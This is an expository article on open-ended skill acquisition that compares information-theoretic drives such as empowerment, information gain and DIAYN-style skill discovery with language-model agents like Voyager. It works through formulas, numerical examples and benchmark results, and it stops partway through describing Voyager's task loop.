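# Open-ended skill acquisition by language-model agents compared with information-theoretic drives

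## What a drive toward mastery is and how information theory measures it

In open-ended skill acquisition, an agent (an animal or a machine) keeps learning new skills without being set a task. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built this into machines in two main ways. In the older approach, a designer picks a quantity from information theory, such as how strongly the agent's actions determine what happens next, and trains the agent to increase it. In the newer approach, a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind chatbots) selects what the agent should try next, and the agent saves what it learns for later use.

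In the technical sense, a drive is whatever in a system makes it keep choosing some kinds of activity over others without an outside task. The term doesn't imply feeling or desire, and whether a machine with a drive wants anything depends on which theory of desire one accepts.

### White and the urge to be effective

The idea of a drive toward mastery comes from psychology. According to Clark Hull's theory, a leading account of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, all behaviour stems from bodily deficits such as hunger and thirst, and whatever reduces these deficits is rewarding. An animal would therefore explore only because exploring had led to food or safety before.

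Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, collects some unexpected findings about animals: hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and monkeys would press a bar to look out of a window. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for hours with no food on offer. According to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, Harlow also found that monkeys rewarded for the puzzles later did less spontaneous exploring than monkeys that received no reward.

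One obvious repair was to add drives for curiosity, manipulation and so on. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, argued that this would change the concept of a drive beyond recognition. Hunger starts from a deficit in the body and ends when the animal eats, whereas exploration is not a response to a deficit and tapers off without a comparable climax. An animal may also seek out novelty that increases its urge to explore, but in Hull's theory only the reduction of a drive can act as a reward.

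White proposed instead to group exploration, manipulation and play under the heading of competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment. He called the motive behind them effectance. His example was the practice that builds skill in grasping, handling and letting go of objects. *The Sage Hill program for competency promotion*, by Durkin, Forster and Linton, reproduces a passage in which White pointed out that this practice cannot serve hunger until the skill is almost perfect. Hunger therefore cannot sustain the practice. Effectance operates in quiet periods, which White called "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis".

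That account explains persuasively why a new motive is necessary, but it is much vaguer about what would satisfy it. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) draw on a recent analysis of the psychological literature that found four meanings of "competence": seeing one's actions have effects, using a skill, performing a task well, and gaining in skill. A machine could have any one of these without the others. Lintunen and colleagues also point out that White's original effectance required the effects to be novel, a condition that later writers dropped. The condition matters because someone who flips the same light switch all afternoon has an effect every time but learns nothing new after the first few flips.

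### Turning a motive into a reward

Researchers mostly used reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning guided by a score, to give machines a drive toward mastery. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward it can expect in the future, where later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

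In an ordinary application, the designer writes a new reward for each problem, such as 1 for winning at backgammon and 0 for losing. But Barto emphasizes that the mathematics allows the reward to come from anywhere. Diagrams usually show the "critic", the component that computes the reward, as part of the environment, although in an animal it is in the nervous system. A pat on the head works as a reward only because the brain converts it into a signal. A critic inside the organism can also respond to the organism's own learning. An intrinsic reward is a training signal that the agent computes from its own experience rather than from success at a task set from outside, and the agent can learn from it with the same algorithm.

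Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, tried this in a simulated playroom that held a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cried out only if the room was dark, the music was playing and the bell rang, so the agent had to achieve several simpler results first. The intrinsic reward was the agent's surprise at conspicuous events. Each skill was an "option", which consists of a policy, a set of states in which the agent may start it, and a condition for stopping. New options could call old ones. Barto and colleagues wanted the reward to fade with repetition so that the agent would move on from the light switch, which restores something like White's demand for novelty.

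Surprise is only one candidate. Information theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon developed for communication, supplies several others, all based on a measure of uncertainty.

### Entropy, mutual information and empowerment

The entropy of a quantity X that can take various values x, each with probability p(x), is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over all the values. Entropy is the average uncertainty about X before one looks, or equally the average amount one learns by looking. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, an example from Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. Something certain to happen has none.

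Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. If X and Y are unrelated, knowing Y removes no uncertainty and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is also symmetric, so an agent's actions carry exactly as much information about the outcomes as the outcomes carry about the actions. When this information is above zero, an observer could use the outcomes to infer something about the actions. DIAYN, a method that trains an agent to behave in ways an observer program can tell apart, relies on this symmetry.

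Now let A be the agent's action, s the state it is in and S′ the state that follows. The mutual information between action and outcome is

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term is large when many different things might happen next. The second is small when the agent's choice of action determines which one happens. An agent therefore scores well when it can control which of many outcomes occurs. An agent watching random static scores low because its actions don't affect what it sees, and an agent in an empty cell scores low because there is little it can change. In Belikov's simplest case, an agent stands in the middle of a grid and moves up, down, left or right with equal probability. Each move reliably leads to a different square, so the mutual information is two bits.

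Empowerment takes one more step. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define it as the largest mutual information the agent could achieve by any way of distributing its choices:

C(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Communication engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, the most information it can carry. For an agent, the actions are the messages, the world is the channel, and the agent's sensors are the receiver. An "action" in the formula may also be a sequence of several moves, with S′ as the state at the end. Empowerment is zero when all actions have the same result and highest when each action has a different result.

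### One hundred actions, two outcomes

The maximum is much harder to compute than the mutual information when the agent acts at random, but random actions can understate how much control the agent has. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, where actions 1 to 99 all lead to state 1 and only action 100 leads to state 2.

There is no chance involved once the agent has acted, so H(S′ | A, s) is zero and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the next state. Suppose the agent chooses uniformly. State 1 then follows with probability 0.99 and state 2 with probability 0.01, and

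I = −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 nats

which Jung and colleagues give as about 0.05. On this measure the agent has almost no influence over what happens.

Suppose instead that it chooses action 100 half the time and spreads the other half over the remaining 99. Each state now follows with probability one half:

I = −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

No distribution can do better than this, because two outcomes never have more entropy than a fair coin. The empowerment of the state is therefore log 2, or one bit. Raising e to the power of each figure gives an effective number of choices, which is about 1.06 for the uniform agent and exactly 2 for empowerment.

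The uniform figure measures how much an agent influences events when it picks each action on its list with equal probability, while empowerment measures how much it could influence them. The uniform figure therefore depends partly on how many duplicates the list contains. Deleting 98 of the 99 redundant actions raises it from 0.056 to 0.69 nats, although the agent can still bring about the same outcomes.

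Jung and colleagues find the best distribution with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from uniform probabilities, raises the probability of actions whose outcomes stand out from the average, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats. In the hundred-action case, one round is enough. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each redundant action by 1/0.99 and that of action 100 by 100. After rescaling, action 100 has a probability of exactly one half.

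Duplicates accumulate naturally when an agent looks several moves ahead. Another of Jung and colleagues' examples is a world with two actions and three states, one of them a trap with no exit. An agent in a state beside the trap has 32 possible sequences of five moves, and a great many end in the trap. With uniform choices, the effective number of options falls to 1.14. Empowerment gives the correct value of 2, because the agent can still choose between two distinguishable futures.

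Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where the taxi can move in four directions, pick up a passenger and drop the passenger off. Empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes. It was low in the corners and high in the centre. It also rose around the square where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was aboard, around the destination. The program had no information about fares. Those squares stood out only because the taxi could do something there that it could not do elsewhere.

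The computation grows quickly with the length of the action sequences. Six actions give 216 sequences of three moves and about 60 million sequences of ten, and the work in each round of the algorithm grows with the square of the number of sequences. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no successful use of empowerment to drive exploration in complex environments.

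Designers therefore tend to train on approximations. Strictly speaking, as Belikov notes, empowerment belongs to a situation and not to a policy, so there is nothing in it to train; what an agent can learn is to head for situations with high capacity and to use the capacity once there. One common shortcut adds a second network that guesses which action the agent took from the states before and after it. With q for that network's probability and π for the policy's, the reward for action a is

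r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

This estimate is high when the action was hard to predict beforehand and easy to identify afterwards. Its average never exceeds the true empowerment, so an agent that increases the average is raising a lower bound on its empowerment.

### Information gain

Empowerment concerns control. Information gain concerns knowledge: it is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. Write θ for the unknown fact, p(θ) for the agent's belief before an observation o, and p(θ | o) for its belief afterwards. Then

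Gain = Σ p(θ | o) log [ p(θ | o) / p(θ) ]

which measures how far the belief moved. Averaged over the observations the agent expects, it equals the mutual information between the observation and θ, so the same quantity is at work in a different place.

A lever shows how much information gain and empowerment can differ. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a lever opens a door and that it does nothing. If the agent pulls the lever and the door opens, it gains one bit of information. A second pull yields no information, because the agent already knows what the lever does. The lever still provides one bit of empowerment, even a year later, because pulling and not pulling lead to different results. Because information gain runs out as the agent learns, it is closer in this respect to White's original effectance, which demands novelty, even though White was writing about control.

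Barto believes that intrinsic motivation exists to build skills for controlling the environment. He contrasts this with the view of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, that it exists to improve an agent's predictive model of the world. A related measure, learning progress, tracks the recent change in how well an agent performs a task or predicts its world.

Information gain has one clear advantage over plain surprise. An agent rewarded for every failed prediction can get stuck watching pure noise, which it can never learn to predict. An agent rewarded for information gain soon gets nothing from the noise, because the noise teaches it nothing about the rules of its world. But this advantage depends on which unknown, θ, the designer chooses. If θ is whether a die is fair, the gain falls toward zero after enough throws. If θ is which face is currently showing, Belikov calculates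 that every throw of a fair die yields ln 6, about 1.79 nats, so the agent can keep earning reward by throwing dice forever.

Empowerment has a similar problem. A switch with many settings is varied and perfectly controllable, so an agent pursuing empowerment may never leave it. Belikov doubts that a cleverer reward can fix the problem and suggests changing the world instead, for example by making energy scarce so that the agent has to search for more.

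### A language model in place of the formula

A person watching the agent at its switch would say it was wasting its time. None of the formulas has a term for that judgment, because their only inputs are probabilities.

Researchers saw early on that they could supply the missing judgement directly. Douglas Lenat's AM program of 1976, which Barto counts among the forerunners of intrinsic motivation in machines, used hand-written rules about what is interesting to guide its search. Writing such rules for a whole world is impractical. A language model offers a way around this because the text it learned from is full of people's opinions about what is worth doing, what is difficult and what to learn first.

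By itself, a language model only takes in text and continues it. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools or a body (often a simulated one) that acts in repeated steps. At each step, ordinary software describes the situation to the model in words, and the model writes an action as a command or a short program. The software runs it and reports what happened, including any error message, and the cycle begins again. The model's internal settings can stay fixed throughout, while the text it receives changes from step to step.

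Such an agent can also get its curriculum, the order in which it attempts tasks, from a language model. The designer writes standing instructions, such as to propose something new that is neither trivial nor out of reach. The software adds a summary of where the agent is, what it has, and what it has done or failed to do so far. The model then generates a task in plain words, and no step requires estimating an entropy.

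When an attempt succeeds, the software can save the working program and a description of it in a skill library. Later it looks up the saved programs that fit the current task and shows them to the model, which can build them into new programs. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) liken the reusable skills of reinforcement learning to functions and subroutines in a programming language. The skills in a skill library are literally subroutines. They have little in common physically with the latent skills of DIAYN, which are behaviours that a trained policy produces when given different arbitrary codes. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, combines a prompted curriculum with such a skill library.

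When a model's judgement replaces the formula in this way, has the drive changed in kind, or only in how it is implemented?

Reinforcement learning accepts a reward from any source, so a language model that scores tasks could replace the critic without changes to the rest of the system. This does not show that only the implementation has changed, because a list of household chores with points attached could also replace the critic, and nobody would call that list a drive toward mastery.

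A definition used by Aubret and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics". A language model judges whether a task is worthwhile entirely by semantics, so under this definition a prompted curriculum is not intrinsic motivation, let alone the same kind. But this conclusion depends on the choice of definition. White, by contrast, thought that interest might lie in a mixture of the familiar and the new, and left open how an organism recognises that mixture.

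The two kinds of drive should respond differently to names and meanings. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so renaming every object in a world would leave the empowerment of each state unchanged. A language model that reads "object 17" instead of "diamond" has lost most of the information it relied on. Meanings matter in the same way. A switch with sixteen settings and a cabinet of sixteen medicines with visibly different effects each offer four bits of control, so an information-theoretic drive would rank them equally, while a language model would very probably send the agent to the medicines. If both kinds of agent still practise much the same things for as long as there is something to learn, the difference between the drives can fairly be called one of implementation. The case for a difference in kind is much stronger if what they practise diverges whenever names and meanings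 do.

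## DIAYN: learning skills by making them distinguishable

Empowerment is a property of a situation, so measuring it doesn't give an agent a set of behaviours to use later. DIAYN uses a closely related quantity to learn skills. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced the method in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), and researchers still use it as the standard comparison for drives based on mutual information.

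A DIAYN agent has a single policy with one extra input, a code z, which is usually a whole number from a fixed list. The agent draws a code at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The policy can respond differently to each code, so each code selects a behaviour, or latent skill. The codes have no meaning before training. They acquire meanings because the agent earns reward for visiting states from which an observer could work out which code it drew.

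### From the objective to the reward

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the code to determine which states the agent visits. They also wanted an observer to recognise the code from those states and not from the actions, since some actions have no visible effect: nobody watching a robot arm hold a cup can tell how hard it is gripping. Finally, they wanted each skill to act as randomly as it could while remaining recognisable, so that the skills would have to keep well apart. With S for states, A for actions and Z for codes, the objective is

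F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

The first term is the mutual information between code and state. The second is the randomness of the actions across all the skills together, and the third subtracts whatever the actions would reveal about the code to someone who already knew the state. Writing out both pieces of mutual information as differences of entropies gives

F = [H(Z) − H(Z | S)] + H(A | S) − [H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z)]

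and H(A | S) cancels, leaving

F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

This version is easier to train on. H(Z) is largest when all codes are equally likely, so Eysenbach and colleagues fix the distribution of codes as uniform. H(Z | S) is the uncertainty about the code that remains after seeing the state, and training should reduce it. H(A | S, Z) is the randomness of the actions within each skill.

The remaining difficulty is H(Z | S). Computing it requires the true probability p(z | s) of each code given each state, which nobody has. DIAYN uses a second neural network instead, the discriminator, which looks at a state and outputs its own estimate q(z | s). On average, log q(z | s) can't exceed log p(z | s), because the gap between them is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative. Therefore

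F ≥ H(A | S, Z) + E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

where E denotes an average over codes and the states they lead to. An agent that raises the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the objective. The quantity inside the brackets is the intrinsic reward:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

It has the same form as the approximate empowerment reward described earlier, with a code in place of an action.

The log p(z) term matters even though p(z) never changes, because it affects whether the agent gets more reward by continuing an episode or ending it. Without the term, the reward would be log q(z | s), which is never above zero, so an agent that could end the episode by falling over would do best to fall over at once. With it, the reward is zero when the discriminator does no better than chance and positive when it does better, so the agent can gain reward by staying in the episode.

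### The training loop

In each training cycle, the agent draws a code and acts on it for up to 1,000 steps. After each step, the discriminator assigns each code a probability based on the new state, and the true code's probability determines the reward. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the policy to increase the reward. The algorithm includes a bonus for random actions, which maximizes the H(A | S, Z) term; Eysenbach and colleagues gave this bonus a weight of 0.1. Meanwhile, the discriminator trains on the visited states, each labelled with the code the agent was using, and gets better at telling the codes apart.

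At the start, the policy moves in much the same aimless way under every code, and the reward is close to zero. Suppose the policy happens to drift left slightly more often under code 3 than under the others. The discriminator learns to associate states on the left with code 3, which raises the reward for reaching them under that code, so the policy goes left more often when it has code 3. Small random differences between codes thus grow into separate behaviours. The same change improves both the policy's reward and the discriminator's accuracy, so training avoids much of the instability of methods in which two networks compete.

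The skills can overlap for part of an episode. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a room. All the skills had to pass through the hallway, where the discriminator could not distinguish them, but the agent learned to leave it because the reward available in the room made up for the low reward in the hallway.

### Four skills and a ceiling

Suppose there are four equally likely codes, so that p(z) is 0.25 and log p(z) is −1.39 in natural logarithms. If the discriminator looks at a state and gives the true code a probability of 0.7, the reward is

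r = ln 0.7 − ln 0.25 = −0.36 + 1.39 = 1.03 nats

The reward is zero when the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 0.25, which is chance. It reaches its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, when the discriminator is certain of the true code. A confident mistake makes the reward negative. If the true code gets a probability of only 0.1, for example, the reward is −0.92.

These figures show how the reward relates to mutual information. Suppose the discriminator's probabilities for that state are correct, with 0.7 for one code and 0.1 for each of the other three. Then 70% of visits to the state receive a reward of 1.03 and 30% receive −0.92, for an average of about 0.45 nats. This average is how much seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the code.

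The ceiling matters because the agent gets close to it early. Raising the discriminator's probability for the correct skill from chance to 0.7 adds 1.03 nats per step, going from 0.7 to 0.99 adds another 0.35, and going from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.01. If a walking robot's four skills are standing one pace north, east, south and west of its starting point, and the discriminator identifies each with a probability of 0.99, the robot earns about 1,376 nats over 1,000 steps. If it learned to run a kilometre in each direction instead, it could earn at most 1,386, an increase of less than 1%, although almost anyone would say that it had mastered more.

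Using more codes could push competence further because it raises the ceiling to ln N, but each doubling adds only 0.69 nats, and the new skills need only differ from the old ones. The bonus for random actions has a larger effect. A robot that moves randomly while standing one pace from the start will sometimes stray into another skill's place, so it needs to keep some distance from the other skills. Eysenbach and colleagues varied the weight of this bonus for a point moving in a box. With a small weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unexplored. A larger weight made them visit a wider variety of states, but too much randomness made it hard for the discriminator to tell them apart. The bonus therefore spreads the skills out, but it does not reward doing anything well.

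### What the skills could do

Eysenbach and colleagues tried the method on simulated bodies of increasing complexity. With six codes, a point that started in the middle of a square learned to move off in six directions. Three simulated robots also learned skills without any task reward. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The ant, which has four legs and receives observations of 111 numbers, learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

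Some of DIAYN's hopper skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard benchmark by hopping or standing for the whole episode. Algorithms trained directly on that benchmark score between 1,000 and 3,000. On the ant benchmark, such algorithms score between 700 and 2,000, and no DIAYN skill scored above 1,000 by running forward. The successes are impressive for an agent trained without the benchmark's reward, but researchers still had to use that reward afterwards to identify the best skill.

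Eysenbach and colleagues also took the best skill for each of the three robots and continued training it on the actual task. Averaged over five runs, it learned faster than a fresh network on all three robots. They did not count the steps spent learning the skills, assuming that such practice is free or shared across many tasks.

In a harder test, a second policy, the controller, chose which skill to run next. The half-cheetah had to clear boxes 25 centimetres high, placed every three metres, and its controller picked a new skill every 10 steps. The ant had to visit five waypoints at the corners of a four-metre square in the right order, earning one point for each waypoint, and its controller picked a new skill every 100 steps. On both tasks the controller beat two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and VIME, an exploration method that rewards information gain.

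The ant did better still when the discriminator saw only the position of its centre of mass. The skills then had to differ in where the ant went, and raising a leg no longer counted as a difference. The formula is written in terms of probabilities and doesn't specify which kind of difference matters, so a designer decided this by choosing the discriminator's inputs.

Eysenbach and colleagues also used the discriminator for imitation, by finding the code that best explained the states an expert had visited. The half-cheetah could copy experts that stood upright, flipped or fell on their faces, but not one that did a handstand. Across 600 further imitation tasks in simpler environments, DIAYN came closer to the expert than several variants of itself, including one with 5 skills instead of 50. The experts in these tasks were other runs of DIAYN, so the results are better evidence that separate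 runs find similar skills than that the skills match what a person would demonstrate.

### VIC and DADS

DIAYN makes the code predictable from each state the agent visits, while its predecessor, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), makes it predictable from where the agent ends up. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra tested VIC in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), using a grid world with 30 codes and occasional random pushes, and the agent learned to reach different places for different codes. The reward had the same kind of ceiling, ln 30, or about 3.4 nats. VALOR, introduced in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018), makes the code predictable from the whole trajectory.

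VIC improved on the older measure of empowerment, in which the agent commits to a sequence of moves in advance. Gregor and colleagues built a square in which some cells allowed only horizontal moves and others only vertical ones, and a wrong move sent the agent to a trap. Moves also failed at random, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. The square had very little empowerment when measured with fixed sequences, but an agent that observed its state before each move learned to reach many parts of it.

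The full version of VIC also learns how often to use each code, as the definition of empowerment requires. This is a poor way to learn skills, because codes that are already distinctive are used more and so get more practice, while the others never improve. When Eysenbach and colleagues added a learned distribution to DIAYN, the effective number of skills fell from 50 to about 5. Standard DIAYN keeps the distribution uniform so that every skill stays in training, although this departs from the exact definition of empowerment.

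DADS, short for Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills, reverses the direction of prediction. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, trained a network to predict the next state s′ from the current state and the code. The agent maximises

I(S′; Z | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z)

so it earns reward when the next state is easy to predict given the true code and would have been unlikely under other codes. The half-cheetah stopped flipping, because nobody can easily predict how it will land. A further benefit is that an agent can plan with the same network, by simulating sequences of skills before running any of them.

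Sharma and colleagues compared DIAYN with DADS on the ant. DIAYN's skills varied much more from one run to the next, and a controller that chose among them could not get the ant to its goal, whereas the same controller succeeded with DADS skills. DIAYN may have succeeded on the waypoints because they formed a four-metre square, while the new goals lay up to 15 metres away along each axis, which gives small errors more time to accumulate. Sharma and colleagues also helped both methods by having them distinguish skills only by horizontal position. Without that restriction, DIAYN did not produce competitive navigation skills.

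### Cheap ways to be different

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable. They relied on the bonus for random actions to make the differences larger, and supported this with a proof for two skills on a square grid. Having each skill wander over its own half of the grid is optimal without the bonus and very nearly optimal with it, and the shortfall shrinks as the grid grows.

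The first part of that proof uses only the fact that the two skills never share a state, so many other pairs of skills would also satisfy it. In this grid, an agent that pushes against a wall stays where it is. Two skills that spend their time pushing into opposite corners would therefore also earn the maximum, ln 2, while visiting only two squares. Only the bonus for random actions favours the skills that move around the grid.

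*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar behaviour in practice. DIAYN agents covered a grid unevenly and often concentrated on corners or other regions with easily distinguished states. Coverage was also poor when the agents received the grid as a colour image, which suggests that the discriminator could not tell the images apart well enough.

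DIAYN can also penalise novelty. When the agent reaches a new state, the discriminator has not yet linked it with any code, so log q(z | s) is likely to be low. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) makes this point about VIC, whose reward has the same term, and concludes that this reward actively discourages exploration. A DIAYN agent can earn the most by returning to states that the discriminator already links with its current code, whereas White's effectance required novelty.

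A better discriminator and longer training may not solve these problems. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a five-state world in which one opening action reveals a hidden bit that determines how the world behaves, while the other opening actions reveal nothing about it. They worked out which sets of skills maximise DIAYN's exact objective, with no learned discriminator, and found that every optimal set takes the revealing action at most half the time. The example is too small to tell us much about how often this happens in larger worlds, but it shows that an agent can maximise the objective and still neglect the most informative action.

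### Which tasks the skills can serve

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) worked out how likely it is that an agent's learned skills include the right one for a task it is given later. Their answer applies to an idealised version of skill learning in worlds with a finite number of states.

They treated each policy as a point. In a world with three states, a policy might spend 50% of its time in the first, 30% in the second and 20% in the third (with later visits counting for less), and these three numbers are its coordinates. The points that policies can reach form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. A reward that depends only on the state corresponds to a direction, and the best policy is the point furthest in that direction. At least one corner is always among the best points for a given reward, and every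 corner is best for some reward.

The mutual information between codes and states equals the average divergence between each skill's point and the average point of all the skills. Maximising it therefore gives weight only to the points furthest from the average, which are corners. So each skill is the best policy for some reward. This result is useful but weaker than it sounds, because a skill that goes to one square and stays there is the best policy for a reward given for being in that square.

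Most corners may have no skill. All the skills must be equally far from the average point, and each new skill adds a constraint on where that point can be, so barring special coincidences in the geometry, there can be no more distinct skills than states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, that means at most ten skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. Additional codes produce duplicates, and in one example with three states the method finds only two distinct skills. If the best policy for a reward lies at a corner with no skill, even the best available skill is suboptimal.

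Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the average of the skills' state distributions is the best starting point for an agent that must choose one before an adversary picks the reward. The agent is then penalised both for the reward it fails to obtain and for how far it moves from its starting distribution. This result supports using such skills as preparation for further learning more than as a finished repertoire. However, it assumes a learner that can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state, while real agents can only adjust their policy's parameters and observe the effect.

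### Rewarding distance

Mutual information does not measure distance. If every path a robot takes became a hundred times longer, an observer with sharp enough sensors could identify the skills exactly as well as before. Several methods try to fix this. An early one, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), rewards skills for moving far apart in ordinary geometric distance. It works when the agent knows its coordinates but fails when it sees only camera images, because the distance between two images is a poor measure of how far apart the places are.

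Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measured distance in time instead: two states are as far apart as the smallest number of steps between them. Their system learns a map φ that turns each state into a point in a small space, under the constraint that states one step apart must lie no more than one unit apart on the map. The code z is now a direction on this map, and the reward is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

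which is the progress made in that direction during one step. Over an episode these rewards add up to the total distance covered in direction z. The ceiling of ln N is gone, and a robot that goes twice as far on the map earns twice as much.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Among the skill-learning methods, METRA had the best coverage in all five, and it was the only method in the comparison that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from camera images. The researchers coloured the floor so that the images would show where the robot was, which is another case of a designer making the relevant difference visible.

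Researchers disagree about whether METRA has really abandoned mutual information. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) showed that the way METRA learns its map closely approximates a standard lower bound on mutual information, and that its reward amounts to a bound on mutual information plus a term that encourages exploration. They used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. They take these results as a defence of mutual information, and they seem to be right about the learned map. But they also found in their experiments that the added term was important for exploration, which implies that distinguishability alone was not enough.

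Other repairs try to control what a skill changes. DUSDi (2024) makes each part of the code informative about one chosen variable, such as the position of one object, and uninformative about the rest. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) also aims to control particular variables with few side effects, and its approach works with distance-based methods like LSD as well. Both methods need a world already divided into meaningful variables.

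### Twenty-four drives in one framework

Most of these studies compared a new method with a few older ones, and the learning algorithms and tests differed between studies. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) put 24 intrinsic rewards into one system. Nine were curiosity methods, which reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Four were entropy methods, which reward visits to rarely seen states. The other eleven, which Keller and colleagues call competency methods, included DIAYN, VIC, DADS, CSF and several versions of empowerment, but not METRA.

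All 24 used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and practises inside it. The world model is a network that predicts what will follow from the agent's actions. During exploration, only the intrinsic reward guided the agent. To measure how useful the resulting world model was for tasks, Keller and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task inside the model and then tested it, in some experiments after limited real practice on the task. They also tried three ways of building the world model, only one of which learns to reconstruct the agent's observations.

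On 25 movement tasks where the agent sensed its own body directly, many of the methods matched an agent trained on the task from the start. Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-style game in which the player gathers materials and crafts tools, was much harder. The agent saw the game only as images, and after five million steps of exploration, the best method reached 51% of the score of the agent trained on the task. Many of the competency and entropy methods that had beaten random behaviour on the movement tasks did no better than random behaviour on Craftax.

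Curiosity methods were the strongest family overall. In Craftax, a very simple method that rewards errors in predicting the next state did especially well without task practice. After 500,000 steps of practice on the game, the best method was Never Give Up, which rewards states that are new both within the episode and over the agent's lifetime. It scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

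Keller and colleagues suspect that competency methods struggle with images because they depend on variational estimators of mutual information, the kind of learned lower bound that DIAYN gets from its discriminator. This fits some of the other evidence, since competency methods also fell well behind in their experiments when a simulated walker had to learn from images, and DIAYN had already done badly with images of a grid. But Keller and colleagues did not test the estimators separately. The objective itself may also be part of the problem, because DIAYN's reward would still have a ceiling of ln N with a perfect estimator, and the five-state example involves no estimator.

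The design also puts skill-learning methods at some disadvantage. The policies that Keller and colleagues trained for the tasks did not inherit the latent skills, and the world model never received the codes. A method like DIAYN was therefore judged only by the experience its skills had collected, although the skills themselves are its main product. Keller and colleagues suggest giving the world model the codes, so that an agent could plan with its skills as DADS does. They expect this might help most with long tasks.

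## Voyager: a language model that sets its own tasks and stores what works

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents a Minecraft agent that saves a new program whenever it succeeds at a task. Later programs can call earlier ones. A DIAYN agent, by contrast, starts with a fixed number of codes and learns at most that many skills, none of which contains another. Minecraft is set in a vast, randomly generated landscape and gives players no goal, but its recipes require tools to be made in a certain order. A player needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds.

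GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, makes nearly all of Voyager's decisions, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 does minor jobs. Neither model's weights change during play. The agent keeps everything it learns as text, in a list of completed and failed tasks and a library of programs.

### One task from proposal to storage

In Wang and colleagues' Voyager, the loop begins when the software asks GPT-4 for a task. The standing instructions describe a player who wants to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide range of tasks and play better than anyone else. They call for a next task that is novel and interesting but not too hard. They also favour rare resources and better tools, and allow repetition only when necessary.

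Below these instructions, the software adds the agent's inventory, equipment, position and health, the blocks and creatures nearby, and the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-3.5 also writes questions about the situation and answers them, sometimes with the help of a Minecraft wiki. The software introduces much of this information in stages as the agent completes its first 15 tasks, so that early proposals stay simple. GPT-4 writes brief reasoning about the agent's progress, then gives the next task in a short phrase such as "Craft 1 stone shovel".

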